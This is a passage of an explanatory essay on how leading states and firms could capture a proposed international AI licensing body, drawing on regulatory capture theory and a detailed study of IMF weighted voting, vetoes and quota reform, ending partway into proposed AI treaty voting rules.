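# Capture of an International AI Licensing Body by Leading States and Firms

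## What an international AI licensing body would do, and what capturing it would mean

An international AI licensing body would be an organisation whose permission a developer needs before training or releasing a frontier AI system. Frontier systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out office work. No such body exists in December 2026. Researchers, companies and politicians have proposed several, usually modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, or on the UN agencies for aviation and shipping. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, calls the international response to AI fragmented and overwhelmingly non-binding. He says that UN members at the 2024 Summit of the Future neither wanted an ambitious institution nor had the money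 for one. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promotes, has no licensing power, and a treaty text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, is only a draft.

A public body is captured when those it regulates, or a few of its members, gain lasting control over its decisions at the expense of its purpose. Anyone who designs a licensing body has to take this risk into account. Economists have studied capture among the regulators of airlines, banking and road haulage. For AI, the evidence has to come from older regulators like these, from existing international organisations and from proposed designs.

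### The steps of a licence

A licensing system requires a company to satisfy an authority before it sells a product, whereas ordinary product law lets it sell first and answer for any harm afterwards. The reason to license frontier AI, according to Belfield (2024) in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is that developers often learn what a system can do only after training or even releasing it, and by then someone may have stolen or misused it.

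The body would first write the licensing criteria. Most proposals use computing power as a stand-in for danger and require a licence when training exceeds a set number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP). Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, gave 10<sup>24</sup> as an example, while Belfield (2024) took 10<sup>26</sup> as the emerging standard. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, so it would have needed a licence only under the lower threshold.

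Next, the applicant submits a description of the planned system, its data and its hardware, and evaluators test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Trager and colleagues would let either the firm or a third party run these evaluations. Belfield expects government institutes and other independent testers to eventually add their own evaluations to the companies'.

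The licensing body can rule on a model twice, once before the training run and once before release. Officials may approve, refuse, or demand more tests and stronger safeguards. They have wide discretion because there is no agreed measure of "acceptably safe".

After the decision, inspectors check that the developer keeps to the terms. In Belfield's scheme, data centres would report how customers use their chips, auditors would send cryptographic queries to random chips to detect hidden training runs, and inspectors might eventually visit. Some existing bodies have strong inspection powers. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can begin a challenge inspection within 12 hours of giving notice, and the state concerned cannot refuse it.

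International bodies are usually weakest at punishing breaches. The IAEA cannot impose penalties, so it reports violations to the UN Security Council, which can. Proposals for AI rely instead on trade restrictions, under which an offender would lose its supply of chips or its access to foreign markets.

Finally, the body has to amend its rules, and AI requires it to do so often. A fixed compute threshold covers less over time because better algorithms let developers get the same result with fewer operations. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use technology, shows how this step can fail. It decides by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked attempts to update its control lists. Exporters must still follow an outdated list, even though it controls the wrong items.

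### Three designs

The proposals differ on which of these steps an international body would take and which it would leave to governments. The loosest of the three designs is the Advanced AI Governance Organization, which Ho, Barnhart and colleagues sketched in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). It would set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance, which they take to include auditing and licensing. They proposed it alongside three other institutions, for scientific consensus, access to AI and safety research. They doubted whether it could write standards fast enough, get the most important states to take part and decide which systems to leave unregulated.

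Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states and leave firms to national regulators. To be certified, a state would have to license frontier models, the companies that train them and large data centres. Certified states would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also withhold chips from those states. In a stricter version, states would have to impose these trade restrictions to be certified, so enforcement would no longer depend on political will. Small states without a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor their firms.

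Belfield's International AI Agency is closer to the nuclear model. It would develop safeguards, monitor and inspect, and spread the benefits of AI research. Unlike Trager's organisation, it would look at individual firms and computing clusters, though Belfield describes the difference as one of degree. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would bar the export of advanced chips to any state without a certified regime. Losing certification could therefore end a country's frontier AI industry.

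All three designs would govern very few companies. Belfield thinks international rules could focus on five to ten of the world's largest. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas each of the controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Investment is just as concentrated by country. Trager and colleagues cite 2022 figures for private AI investment of about $47 billion in the United States, $13 billion in China and $4 billion in the United Kingdom, the next largest; the US government spent roughly $3 billion. The leading states, meaning those that host frontier developers or control the chips and data centres they need, are mainly the United States and China. Belfield counts the small number of companies as an advantage, since a regulator can watch ten more easily than ten thousand. But a small group can also organise more easily, and a regulator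 that depends on its members for information has few other sources.

### What counts as capture

The concept of capture comes from the economics of regulation. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and serves mainly the industry's interests, rather than chiefly protecting the public. He treated the state's power to coerce as a good that firms demand and politicians supply. Firms may want subsidies, barriers against new rivals, measures that weaken competing products, or fixed prices. An established industry often prefers barriers to subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of the subsidy. The public loses, but each voter loses too little to study the matter, while a firm with a lot at stake will pay for campaigns and fund-raisers.

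Stigler overstated his case. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, observe that businesses often fight costly new rules and lose, and that the United States deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas within about a decade of his article. ProMarket (2021) also finds too many cases of industry opposition to new regulation for capture to explain them all. These objections weaken Stigler's account of why regulators are created more than his account of what can happen to a regulator once it has the power to grant or refuse entry.

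Later writers have used "capture" loosely. Ernesto Dal Bó's definition, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes, covers any process by which special interests affect state intervention. By that definition, a company that corrects an error in a draft rule has captured the regulator. No AI licensing body could avoid such influence because, as Trager and colleagues point out, a small number of private organisations hold most of the expertise needed to write standards. The proposals themselves were subject to it, since employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI co-authored Ho's paper and two Microsoft employees co-authored Trager's.

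Influence is legitimate as long as a firm or state offers evidence and arguments that others can check and answer, and the body remains free to decide otherwise. It becomes capture when the body can no longer do so in practice, whatever its statute provides. Capture does not require bribery. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) points to gaps in expertise, "revolving doors" through which staff move between regulator and industry, and power over the agenda. Experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* named power over the agenda most often.

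### Leniency and exclusion

Capture harms the public when the licensing body treats insiders leniently or denies licences to competitors who deserve them.

The usual example of leniency is the Minerals Management Service, the US agency that oversaw offshore drilling until the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed eleven workers in April 2010. According to Third Bit's blog post *Regulatory Capture* (2026), federal investigators found that drilling companies had given the agency meals and gifts and had sometimes paid it unlawfully. The government then abolished it. Carrigan and Coglianese are more cautious, listing the oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident among disasters for which critics blamed regulators who had "purportedly" become subservient. Their caution is fair, because a regulator may also miss a danger if it lacks money or skill. An AI licensing body would be lenient if it accepted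 safety evidence from an established developer that it would reject from an unfamiliar one.

The record on exclusion is starker. The Civil Aeronautics Board licensed American airlines, and Stigler noted in 1971 that it had not allowed one new trunk line since its creation in 1938. An essay from the Hoover Institution reports the same through 1978 and describes the Board as a compliant ally of the large carriers. In road haulage, the number of licensed carriers had likewise fallen steadily by the time Stigler wrote, even though the freight they moved had grown immensely and more than 5,000 applicants a year were seeking new certificates.

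A licence is meant to exclude some developers. One that cannot protect its model from theft should be refused, however new or poor it is. The harm comes from refusing late entrants, whether states or firms, that could meet the criteria. Belfield's figures suggest this would not happen often to AI companies. He expects frontier training to require cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, which keeps out start-ups and universities with or without a licence, and he puts the cost of compliance at a small fraction of the total. But his argument assumes that progress will continue to depend on ever more computing power. If better algorithms let smaller developers reach dangerous capabilities, cost would no longer keep them out, and the licence would become the main barrier. States are exposed in either case, since a country that fails certification under his scheme loses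 its chips.

### When a state champions its companies

Firms and states want different things from a licensing body. A firm wants quick approval, protection for its trade secrets and, if Stigler is right, fewer rivals. A state may want military or economic advantage, and Trager and colleagues warn that some governments might use the organisation's monitoring to learn about the most advanced firms in rival states. Firms and states also hold different kinds of power. Chesterman notes that governments retain power over markets, infrastructure, strategic inputs and the firms themselves, while a few companies decide what to build, how quickly and with what safeguards.

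In an organisation whose members are governments, a company has no vote, but its home government does. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, describe a contest on two levels, in which governments use AI rules to promote national interests against other governments, while companies sometimes try to capture the rules. The two levels combine when a company persuades its home government that what is good for the company is good for the country. The government then argues the company's case abroad as a matter of national interest, and other members can no longer tell whether it has been captured or is pursuing its own policy.

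The three designs can be captured in different ways. Under Trager's scheme, a company needs influence only over its national regulator, provided its government can protect the national certificate from challenge. Under Belfield's, inspectors deal with the company directly, so the company can also put pressure on the international staff. Direct inspection makes it harder for a friendly home regulator to hide a problem, but it also gives the inspectors access to secrets that other states would like, and the leading states may refuse to join for that reason.

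A state and its companies do not always act together. A government can discipline a domestic company with the same powers it uses to support one, for example by restricting its exports or stopping a release.

### Whether AI is a special case

Thomas Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture*, published in *AI & Society* in August 2025, holds that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture, according to the abstract reproduced by Longterm Wiki. Metcalf accepts that researchers, politicians and the public support safety rules, but worries that powerful organisations will use those rules to enrich themselves unjustly. *Law Proofing the Future* takes three reasons for this risk from the article. First, innovation is rapid, so rules age quickly and regulators keep returning to industry for advice on the next version. Second, companies know far more about their systems than regulators do.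 Third, resources are concentrated, which gives a handful of firms the motive and the means to press their case.

Each reason is stronger for an international body, which must recruit from the same small pool of experts as the companies and negotiate every revision among governments. But Metcalf's definition is too narrow for such a body, because a state that skews licensing decisions to hold back a military rival could defeat the system's purpose without enriching anyone.

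It is harder to establish how much capture has already occurred in AI policy. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* examined 100 articles published around the negotiation of the EU's AI Act and three global AI summits, and found 249 cases that fit its patterns of corporate capture. The count covers reported behaviour around events that were bound to attract lobbyists, and it does not show how many decisions would have gone differently without lobbying.

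Opponents of regulation use the same idea. The R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, applies the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI. The theory is named after two groups that gained from bans on alcohol sales. Baptists supplied the moral argument for the bans, and bootleggers profited from them. The institute casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists capture as one of several reasons against a central government regulator, and adds that capture can happen without corruption.

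The risk critics describe is real, but it doesn't justify rejecting all licensing. Almost every safety rule costs a small firm proportionately more than a large one, so a critic who treats any benefit to incumbents as proof of capture could condemn all such rules. Carrigan and Coglianese note that a regulation may serve both an industry and the public. Without licensing, the leading companies would also keep their power to decide what to release. Their conduct only loosely fits the role of the bootlegger, who supports regulation for private gain. Chesterman finds that they increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals in practice. This suggests that weak rules are the more immediate danger, though rules that keep out rivals could follow once a licensing system is in place.

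### A test for capture

A charge of capture therefore needs more evidence than an incumbent being pleased with a decision. It helps to ask who gains from the decision, whether the body's stated criteria would have produced it if applied honestly, and whether outsiders could have changed it.

Stigler's study of truck weight limits in the early 1930s shows why an industry's gain from a rule is not enough to prove capture. He found that American states set stricter limits where railway hauls were short, which is where trucks competed most with trains, and he inferred that the railways had shaped the rules. Carrigan and Coglianese report another explanation: states with long hauls may have had fewer people, and so less reason to fear heavy trucks. The railways gained either way, but a regulator concerned only with safety might have set the same limits. Concern for roads or safety cannot explain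 the rule in Texas and Louisiana, which allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train.

The third question distinguishes a bad decision from lasting control. If a refused applicant can see the reasons, challenge the evidence and win before an independent panel, the system can correct its mistake. Companies that wanted to compete with the established US airlines had to wait about forty years for the politics to change. For a licensing body, "outsiders" would include late entrants, states without frontier developers and independent scientists. The answer to the third question will often depend on whether the body publishes enough for them to ask the second.

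Leading states and firms could gain control of a licensing body through:

- votes weighted by money or economic size;
- board seats reserved for technically advanced states;
- dependence on a few large funders;
- staff on loan from governments;
- technical standards that companies help to write;
- tests that need the tested company's cooperation;
- threats to leave, and pressure outside the formal rules.

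## How weighted votes become control: the International Monetary Fund

A founding treaty has to allocate votes among members. Under weighted voting, members have different numbers of votes, for example according to economic size or investment. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that are short of foreign currency, has voted this way since its creation in 1944. The United States, one of its 191 members, has about a sixth of the votes, which is enough to block any change to the IMF's constitution. We can learn from the IMF's record how economic weight turns into votes and why a state that gains a veto this way rarely loses it, but not how governments would vote on a rival's AI model, because the IMF doesn't license anything.

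### How the IMF sets a quota

Every IMF member pays a subscription called a quota. The quota determines most of the member's votes, guides how much it may borrow, and fixes its share of any new special drawing rights (SDRs), a reserve asset that the IMF creates and uses as its unit of account. Governments negotiating over votes are therefore also negotiating over what they must pay and what help they can expect in a crisis.

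A formula from 2008 gives each member a "calculated" quota share. Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques (2025), in *A Challenging Imperative*, set it out as follows:

calculated quota share = (0.5 × GDP + 0.3 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)<sup>0.95</sup>

Each variable is the member's share of the world total. GDP is a three-year average that gives 60 percent weight to output at market exchange rates and 40 percent to output at purchasing power parity, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries. Openness is the sum of a country's current payments to and from the rest of the world, averaged over five years. Variability measures how much a country's receipts and capital flows vary around their trend, as a rough sign of how likely it is to need help. Reserves are official holdings of foreign currency, gold and similar assets. The exponent narrows the gap between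 large and small members, so a country whose weighted total is 20 times another's gets about 17 times the share. The IMF then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent.

These technical choices affect how many votes each country gets. In 142 of 190 member countries, most of them poorer, output is larger at purchasing power parity than at market rates, so a blend that leans towards market rates gives those countries fewer votes. The openness variable favours rich trading states. Ten countries account for 54 percent of the world total for openness, and all of them except China are high-income. Colodenco and colleagues object that this variable counts cross-border flows twice. A country with heavy foreign trade arguably has more at stake in stable currencies, which is a reason to include openness in the formula but doesn't determine how much weight it should get.

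The IMF's quota formula is only advisory. Governments negotiate the actual quotas, which can differ widely from the formula's results. Under the formula, the United States would hold 14.8 percent of quotas and China 14.6 percent, but they actually hold 17.4 and 6.4 percent. In 1944, the founders considered national income, reserves, trade and fluctuations in exports, but Colodenco and colleagues report that the founders picked variables and weights to fit the shares that the major economies had already settled among themselves.

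When members enlarge the Fund, they can raise every quota by the same percentage, distribute the new quotas by the formula, or make special increases for chosen countries. An equal percentage increase leaves every member's share unchanged. Such increases have historically made up an average of 70 percent of quota growth, according to one estimate cited by Colodenco and colleagues.

Whether a country has too few votes depends on the measure. The Congressional Research Service's *China’s Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, describes the United States as underrepresented relative to its share of world GDP, and says Washington chose to give up voting share over the years to make room for new members. By the IMF's formula, however, the US quota share is 2.65 percentage points too high. China is underrepresented on both measures. Its share of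 world GDP in current dollars rose from 3.6 percent in 2000 to 17.7 percent in 2024.

### From quotas to votes

An IMF member gets one vote for every 100,000 SDRs of its quota, plus basic votes, which are the same for every member. Basic votes therefore make up a larger share of the total for members with small quotas. Ethiopia's quota of 300.7 million SDRs yields 3,007 of its 4,459 votes, according to Yaregal (2026) in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*. The other 1,452, nearly a third, must be basic votes. The same number would be less than 0.2 percent of the US total, which was 831,407 in the IMF's *Appendix IV. Executive Directors and voting power* (2017).

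Each member used to have 250 basic votes, a fixed number that counted for less whenever quotas grew. The amended rule, in a text that the IMF drew up for the 2008 reform, sets basic votes at 5.502 percent of all votes and divides them equally. With 191 members, the conversion is:

voting share = 0.94498 × quota share + 0.0288 percentage points

The first number is what remains after basic votes, and the second is one member's portion of them. Applied to the quota figures in Colodenco and colleagues, the rule gives these results:

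| Member | Quota share now | Voting share now | Quota share under the formula | Voting share under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.4% | 16.5% | 14.8% | 14.0% |
| China | 6.4% | 6.1% | 14.6% | 13.8% |
| Japan | 6.5% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 4.1% |

Accounts of the IMF often use quota share and voting share interchangeably. The mistake is harmless today because the United States has more than 15 percent of both, but it would matter if quotas were realigned. By the conversion above, a member needs more than about 15.8 percent of quotas to hold more than 15 percent of the votes. A deal that left the United States with 15.5 percent of quotas would therefore end its veto, even though its quota share would still be above 15 percent.

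### Why 16.5 percent is enough

Most IMF decisions, including those on loans, need only a majority of the votes cast. The Articles of Agreement, the Fund's founding treaty, require larger majorities for certain matters. The examples below come from an IMF table and, for quotas, from the treaty text that Justice Canada publishes.

| Decision threshold | Examples | Blocking share |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes cast | Loans; extra time for members to consent to a quota increase | Half |
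| 70 percent of all votes | Interest rate on SDRs; suspension of a member's voting rights | More than 30 percent |
| 85 percent of all votes | Any change in quotas; new SDRs; sale of gold; expulsion of a member; amendment of the Articles | More than 15 percent |

If the United States votes against a proposal in the last row or abstains, the proposal fails, because the other 190 members together hold only 83.5 percent of the votes. No other state can do this alone. The euro area and the United Kingdom, with about 26 percent of quotas between them, could block a proposal together, and so could the emerging and developing economies, which hold about 40 percent of the votes. But each group would have to stay united.

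The original Articles, as printed in U.S. Statutes at Large, set a lower threshold, requiring four-fifths of the votes to change quotas. Under that rule the United States would no longer have a veto, because a member would need more than 20 percent of the votes to block a change. Its veto therefore depends as much on the higher threshold as on its votes. Anyone who drafts a voting rule for a new body has to check both the threshold and the members' vote shares, because a member whose share falls can keep its veto if the threshold rises.

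A veto also shapes what even critics propose, so the state that holds it seldom has to use it. Colodenco and colleagues looked for reforms that would give poorer countries more say, but they first discarded every option that would cost the United States or the euro area its veto, or give one to China. They thought no such option could pass, and did not defend the restriction as fair.

### Counting votes and measuring power

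A power index measures how often a member's vote changes the result, which can be far out of proportion to the number of votes the member has. The Banzhaf index considers every possible combination of supporters and counts those in which the proposal passes with the member's vote and fails without it.

Suppose A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a proposal needs 51. There are eight possible combinations of supporters, including none at all, and three of them pass:

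- A and B, with 99 votes. Both are decisive, since neither can reach 51 alone.
- A and C, with 51 votes. Both are decisive again.
- A, B and C, with 100 votes. Only A is decisive, because A could win with either partner, while B and C without A have only 50.

A casts three of the five decisive votes, and B and C cast one each, so A has 60 percent of the power and B and C have 20 percent each. B's 49 votes give it no more power than C's single vote, because A can win with either of them and neither can win without A.

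Raising the voting threshold changes how power is divided among members and how likely a proposal is to pass. The sociologist James Coleman proposed measuring that likelihood, a body's power to act, as the fraction of all possible combinations of yes and no votes that would pass a proposal.

| Votes needed | Combinations that pass | Power of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 3 of 8 | 60%, 20%, 20% |
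| 85 | 2 of 8 | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| 100 | 1 of 8 | 33%, 33%, 33% |

C can never affect the outcome if a decision needs 85 votes. If it needs 100, all three members are equal, but only in the sense that any one of them can block a decision.

The economist Dennis Leech made this calculation for the whole IMF in *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund* (2002), using the distribution of votes in 1999. The United States then had about 17 percent of the votes. Leech found that its power over ordinary decisions was considerably greater than that, because the other votes were scattered among many much smaller holders and its bloc often decided the outcome. When a decision required a special majority, the United States could still veto proposals but had little power to get them passed. Special majorities also severely reduced the Fund's own power to act. Leech recommended that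 the IMF use simple majorities for all decisions and set members' votes by working backwards from the power each ought to have.

Abolishing the 85 percent rule, as that advice suggests, would remove the US veto, but it would also increase the number of decisions over which the United States has more power than its votes imply. Leech's answer was to adjust the votes as well, which means persuading the United States to accept fewer.

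The index also assumes, unrealistically, that every combination of supporters is equally likely. Governments vote with their allies and trading partners, and some combinations never occur. An Executive Board handles the IMF's day-to-day business, and small members seldom cast their own votes there. The 2017 list shows one director, Anthony De Lannoy, voting on behalf of at least a dozen countries, including Belgium (65,571 votes) and Armenia (2,752). A director must cast all of these votes the same way, so Armenia's influence depends on what it can obtain inside its group. An index that treats Armenia as an independent voter overstates its power on the Board.

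Leech's result about the power to act doesn't depend much on these details. It matters for licensing because a high voting threshold makes existing rules hard to change. If each revision of an AI licensing body's compute thresholds or tests needed 85 percent of the vote, a state with a blocking share could vote no to keep an outdated rule that suited its companies, as any member of the Wassenaar Arrangement already can.

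### Do votes decide who gets a loan?

The US veto does not extend to loans, which need only a majority, and the US share of 16.5 percent of the votes is far short of that. If loans still follow American interests, the United States must be relying on allies on the Board, its influence over the staff, or other members' reluctance to oppose it.

In *The High Politics of IMF Lending* (1999), Strom Thacker tested whether closeness to the United States helped to predict which developing countries received IMF loans between 1985 and 1994, after allowing for their economic condition. He measured closeness by their votes in the UN General Assembly on questions that the US State Department had marked as important. Countries that moved towards the American position were significantly more likely to get a loan. This movement predicted loans more clearly than the position a country already held, as one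 would expect if loans rewarded governments for changing sides. Thacker also found that politics mattered more after the Cold War than before.

One problem with this design is that the same event can cause both the vote and the loan. A new government that favours open markets may side with Washington at the UN and also want an IMF programme, without anyone having made a deal. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland reduced this problem in *Global Horse Trading* (2009) by studying the temporary members of the UN Security Council, which hold ten of its fifteen seats for two years at a time. Regional custom and elections largely decide who gets these seats, and a country's finances have little influence, but its vote matters much more to the great powers while it is a member. Using data on 191 countries from 1951 to 2004, the paper found that temporary members were more likely to be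 in an IMF programme, even after accounting for economic and political conditions and for lasting differences between countries.

*Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015), by the same researchers, examines the conditions attached to IMF loans, such as cuts in public spending or changes to the tax system. Across as many as 314 loan arrangements with 101 countries between 1992 and 2008, Security Council members had about 30 percent fewer conditions than other borrowers. The paper concludes that the IMF's major shareholders exchange easier terms for influence on the Council.

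These results have other possible explanations. A government has to apply for a loan, so the first result may partly reflect demand. A country on the Security Council might apply because it expects to be treated well, or because it is more active abroad. Demand is a less convincing explanation for the lighter conditions. Creditor governments may also want to rescue countries that owe money to the creditors' own banks, in which case their motive is commercial and UN votes matter less than they seem to. IMF staff may soften a programme without instruction because they expect the Board to approve it more readily, or may favour lending because it gives the Fund more to do. The political scientist Randall Stone has argued that powerful states set the formal rules aside when their urgent interests are at stake.

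The Congressional Research Service cites several further studies in which US allies secured more favourable programmes from the international lenders, so the pattern does not depend on a single dataset. The evidence for political favouritism in lending is good, but the evidence that voting weight causes it is much weaker. Establishing that would require a large change in voting shares while American power outside the IMF stayed the same, and shares have changed too little for that. Licences would resemble loans in that officials would prepare them case by case for a board to approve. A fairer distribution of votes would help when the board changes its rules, but it might do little for an applicant whose file the staff have already treated less generously than a favoured rival's.

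### Why the shares resist correction

The Articles require the IMF to review quotas at least every five years. Colodenco and colleagues count sixteen general reviews since 1944, nine of which led to quota increases. Three features of the rules make it hard for a review to shift votes from one country to another.

A change in quotas needs 85 percent of the vote, so the United States can veto any reduction in its own veto power. Paulo Nogueira Batista, quoted by Colodenco and colleagues, says that "veto power is used to protect veto power." The original Articles also said that no member's quota could change without its consent, and consent remains part of the process. In practice, the Fund does not cut the quota of a country that has too much. Other countries' quotas have to grow faster instead, so a correction usually has to wait until members agree that the Fund needs more money. Some governments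 also need approval at home, which in the United States means an act of Congress.

IMF members last agreed to realign their shares in 2010, increasing those of China, Brazil and India mainly at the expense of European countries. The US Congress did not approve the change until a budget deal in December 2015, Lawder and Shalal of Reuters report, and the accompanying reform of the Board took effect in January 2016. China became the third-largest shareholder, behind the United States and Japan. By then it was also setting up the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has 26.4 percent of the votes. The Congressional Research Service notes that many observers see China's frustration with its IMF share as one of the reasons.

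In December 2023 members approved the next increase, which raised every quota by 50 percent and left voting shares unchanged. Central Banking's *IMF members approve 50% increase in quotas* notes that the vote was not unanimous and that many countries had demanded a reallocation. The United States had pushed for this outcome and, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2023), a group that monitors the IMF and the World Bank, made any realignment conditional on China "respecting the roles and norms of the IMF" and helping to strengthen the monetary system. Members promised to work on a new distribution, possibly with a new formula, by June 2025.

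Even an increase that preserved the American veto has stalled in Congress. It would require no budget outlay, since it would largely move US money from a separate crisis facility into the quota. Treasury secretaries of both parties have supported it, but the spending bill Congress passed in early March 2026 left it out. Lawder and Shalal explain that some Republicans think it favours China because of the promise to revise shares later. The administration put the request into its budget for the following year. Meanwhile, the Fund has kept extending the deadline for members to consent. Each extension needs only a majority of the votes cast, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent under the 16th GRQ*. The latest, in the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026), ran to 15 November 2026. A month before that date, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent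 was still seeking approval from Congress, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

The promised realignment, part of the 17th review, has been delayed further. The Bretton Woods Project (2025) reports that a June 2025 deadline for possible approaches was replaced by a spring 2026 deadline for "a set of principles to guide future discussions." The IMF (2026) published these in April as the Diriyah Guiding Principles. Under them, shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy, the poorest should be protected, and no member's share should undergo "excessive change" in a single review. The principles contain no figures. Members disagree about whether the 2008 formula is still adequate but have agreed to develop a new one.

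Bessent's conditions could delay a realignment indefinitely. He said in October 2026 that the Fund has enough resources, that future reviews should depend on whether it needs more, and that any realignment must rest on a new formula. If the Fund needs no more money, there will be no new quotas to distribute, and if it does, members will still have to agree on a formula for distributing them. A month earlier, finance ministers and central bank governors of the BRICS countries, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, had called for a stronger voice for emerging economies, according to Reuters' *BRICS finance chiefs urge reform of global development financial institutions* (2026). Under the present rules, these countries could together block other changes, but they cannot secure that stronger voice without Washington's agreement.

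### The creditors' case

The usual defence of weighted voting is that the IMF lends its members' money. Most members are potential borrowers. If each member had one vote, the borrowers could approve large loans to themselves on easy terms, and the countries that supply the money would stop, leaving the Fund with nothing to lend. The Diriyah principles contain a mild version of this idea, that a voice in the Fund brings rights and also responsibilities, including "effective support" for the Fund.

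This is a good argument for giving creditors a strong say over loans. It is a weaker argument for the veto, which applies to the distribution of votes rather than to loans. It also doesn't support the current shares, because if money should buy influence, a country willing to contribute more should be able to buy more. The Congressional Research Service acknowledges that a larger share for China could bring in additional resources, but explains that the United States is reluctant because China might use the votes to advance policies contrary to US interests. A state may reasonably worry about that, but the worry is about rivalry between great powers, not protecting creditors.

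Leading AI states could make a similar case for weighted votes in a licensing body. They would contribute companies, chips and access to data centres, and they might refuse to join if states without an AI industry could outvote them. But when the IMF makes a bad loan, its creditors stand to lose money, whereas a dangerous system approved by a licensing body could harm any country, including those with hardly any votes. Contribution is therefore a poorer measure of a member's stake than it is at the IMF, even if it remains a fair guide to whose cooperation the body needs.

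### Safeguards for weighted voting

The simplest change would be to increase basic votes. They made up 11.3 percent of the total when the IMF began, rose to about 16 percent in the late 1950s as new members joined, and had fallen to 2 percent just before the 2008 reform. The reform raised them to 5.502 percent and, according to an IMF report, added a mechanism that keeps this share constant. Returning to 11.3 percent would help most developing countries, but the United States would still have about 15.5 percent of the votes at its present quota, enough to keep its veto. It would lose the veto only if basic votes rose above roughly 14.4 percent. China's share would also fall, from 6.1 to 5.7 percent if basic votes returned to 11.3 percent, so Colodenco and colleagues would combine the increase with a quota adjustment in China's favour.

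A cap would limit how many votes any member can have. The exponent in the quota formula is a mild version, and Colodenco and colleagues propose lowering it from 0.95 to about 0.90, so that a country with 20 times another's weighted total would get about 15 times the share. A hard cap offers more protection if the drafters set it with the decision threshold in mind. Capping every member at exactly 15 percent would end the lone veto under an 85 percent rule, but a capped state could still block a decision with any one ally. If the IMF applied its formula in full, the United States would have 14.0 percent and would need only one ally with slightly more than 1 percent. To make a blocking group hard to assemble, the cap has to be well below the blocking share, or the decision threshold has to be lowered.

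A double majority requires a proposal to pass two counts. The IMF already uses one for amendments to its Articles, which need three-fifths of the members and 85 percent of the votes, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement*. The Bretton Woods Project (2020) reports that campaigners want other major decisions to require a majority of states as well as of voting shares. This would prevent a few rich members from imposing a policy on the rest, but one of them could still block a policy, and the second count would add another way for proposals to fail. A new body could avoid these problems by lowering the weighted threshold when it adds the count of states. If safety rules needed, say, 60 percent of the weighted votes and a majority of members, no state with 16.5 percent could block a stricter rule alone, and the largest states could not pass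 a weaker one without wide support.

Automatic recalculation would address the IMF's main failure, which is that quota shares do not keep up with changes in the world economy unless the members who would lose share agree. Most of what this requires already exists. The IMF has published updated quota data every year since 2019, but the results are not binding. If they were, the current formula would more than double China's share and take votes from many of the countries reformers want to help. Sub-Saharan Africa would lose 0.8 percentage points of quota and Latin America and the Caribbean about 1.5, because their economies have grown slowly. An automatic rule would therefore need a floor under the poorest members' shares, and probably a limit on how far any share could move at one time.

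The IMF's basic votes show that automatic rules can work on a small scale. Their share of total votes shrank for decades under the old rule as quotas grew, but the new rule keeps it at 5.502 percent without further negotiation. Extending an automatic rule to all votes would be far harder at the IMF, where everyone can calculate who would lose and the biggest loser has a veto. A licensing body could write such a rule into its founding treaty, while states are still unsure which of them will lead in AI in twenty years. The current leaders would have the most reason to object, but they would have no existing votes to defend.

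## Voting rules proposed for international AI bodies

Three texts on international AI bodies give enough detail for a reader to count the votes. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would create a coalition that licenses or forbids other people's training runs but builds no AI itself. A plan modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, would have governments build the most advanced AI together, through a project that would also rule on its members' own large training runs. The third text is the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 states signed in July 2026. WAICO neither builds nor licenses AI, but its agreement shows how states without an AI industry might vote.

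### A council of two

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and further training of existing models above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and these ceilings would need approval, and smaller runs would not. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so the licences would cover only models trained with less compute than that.

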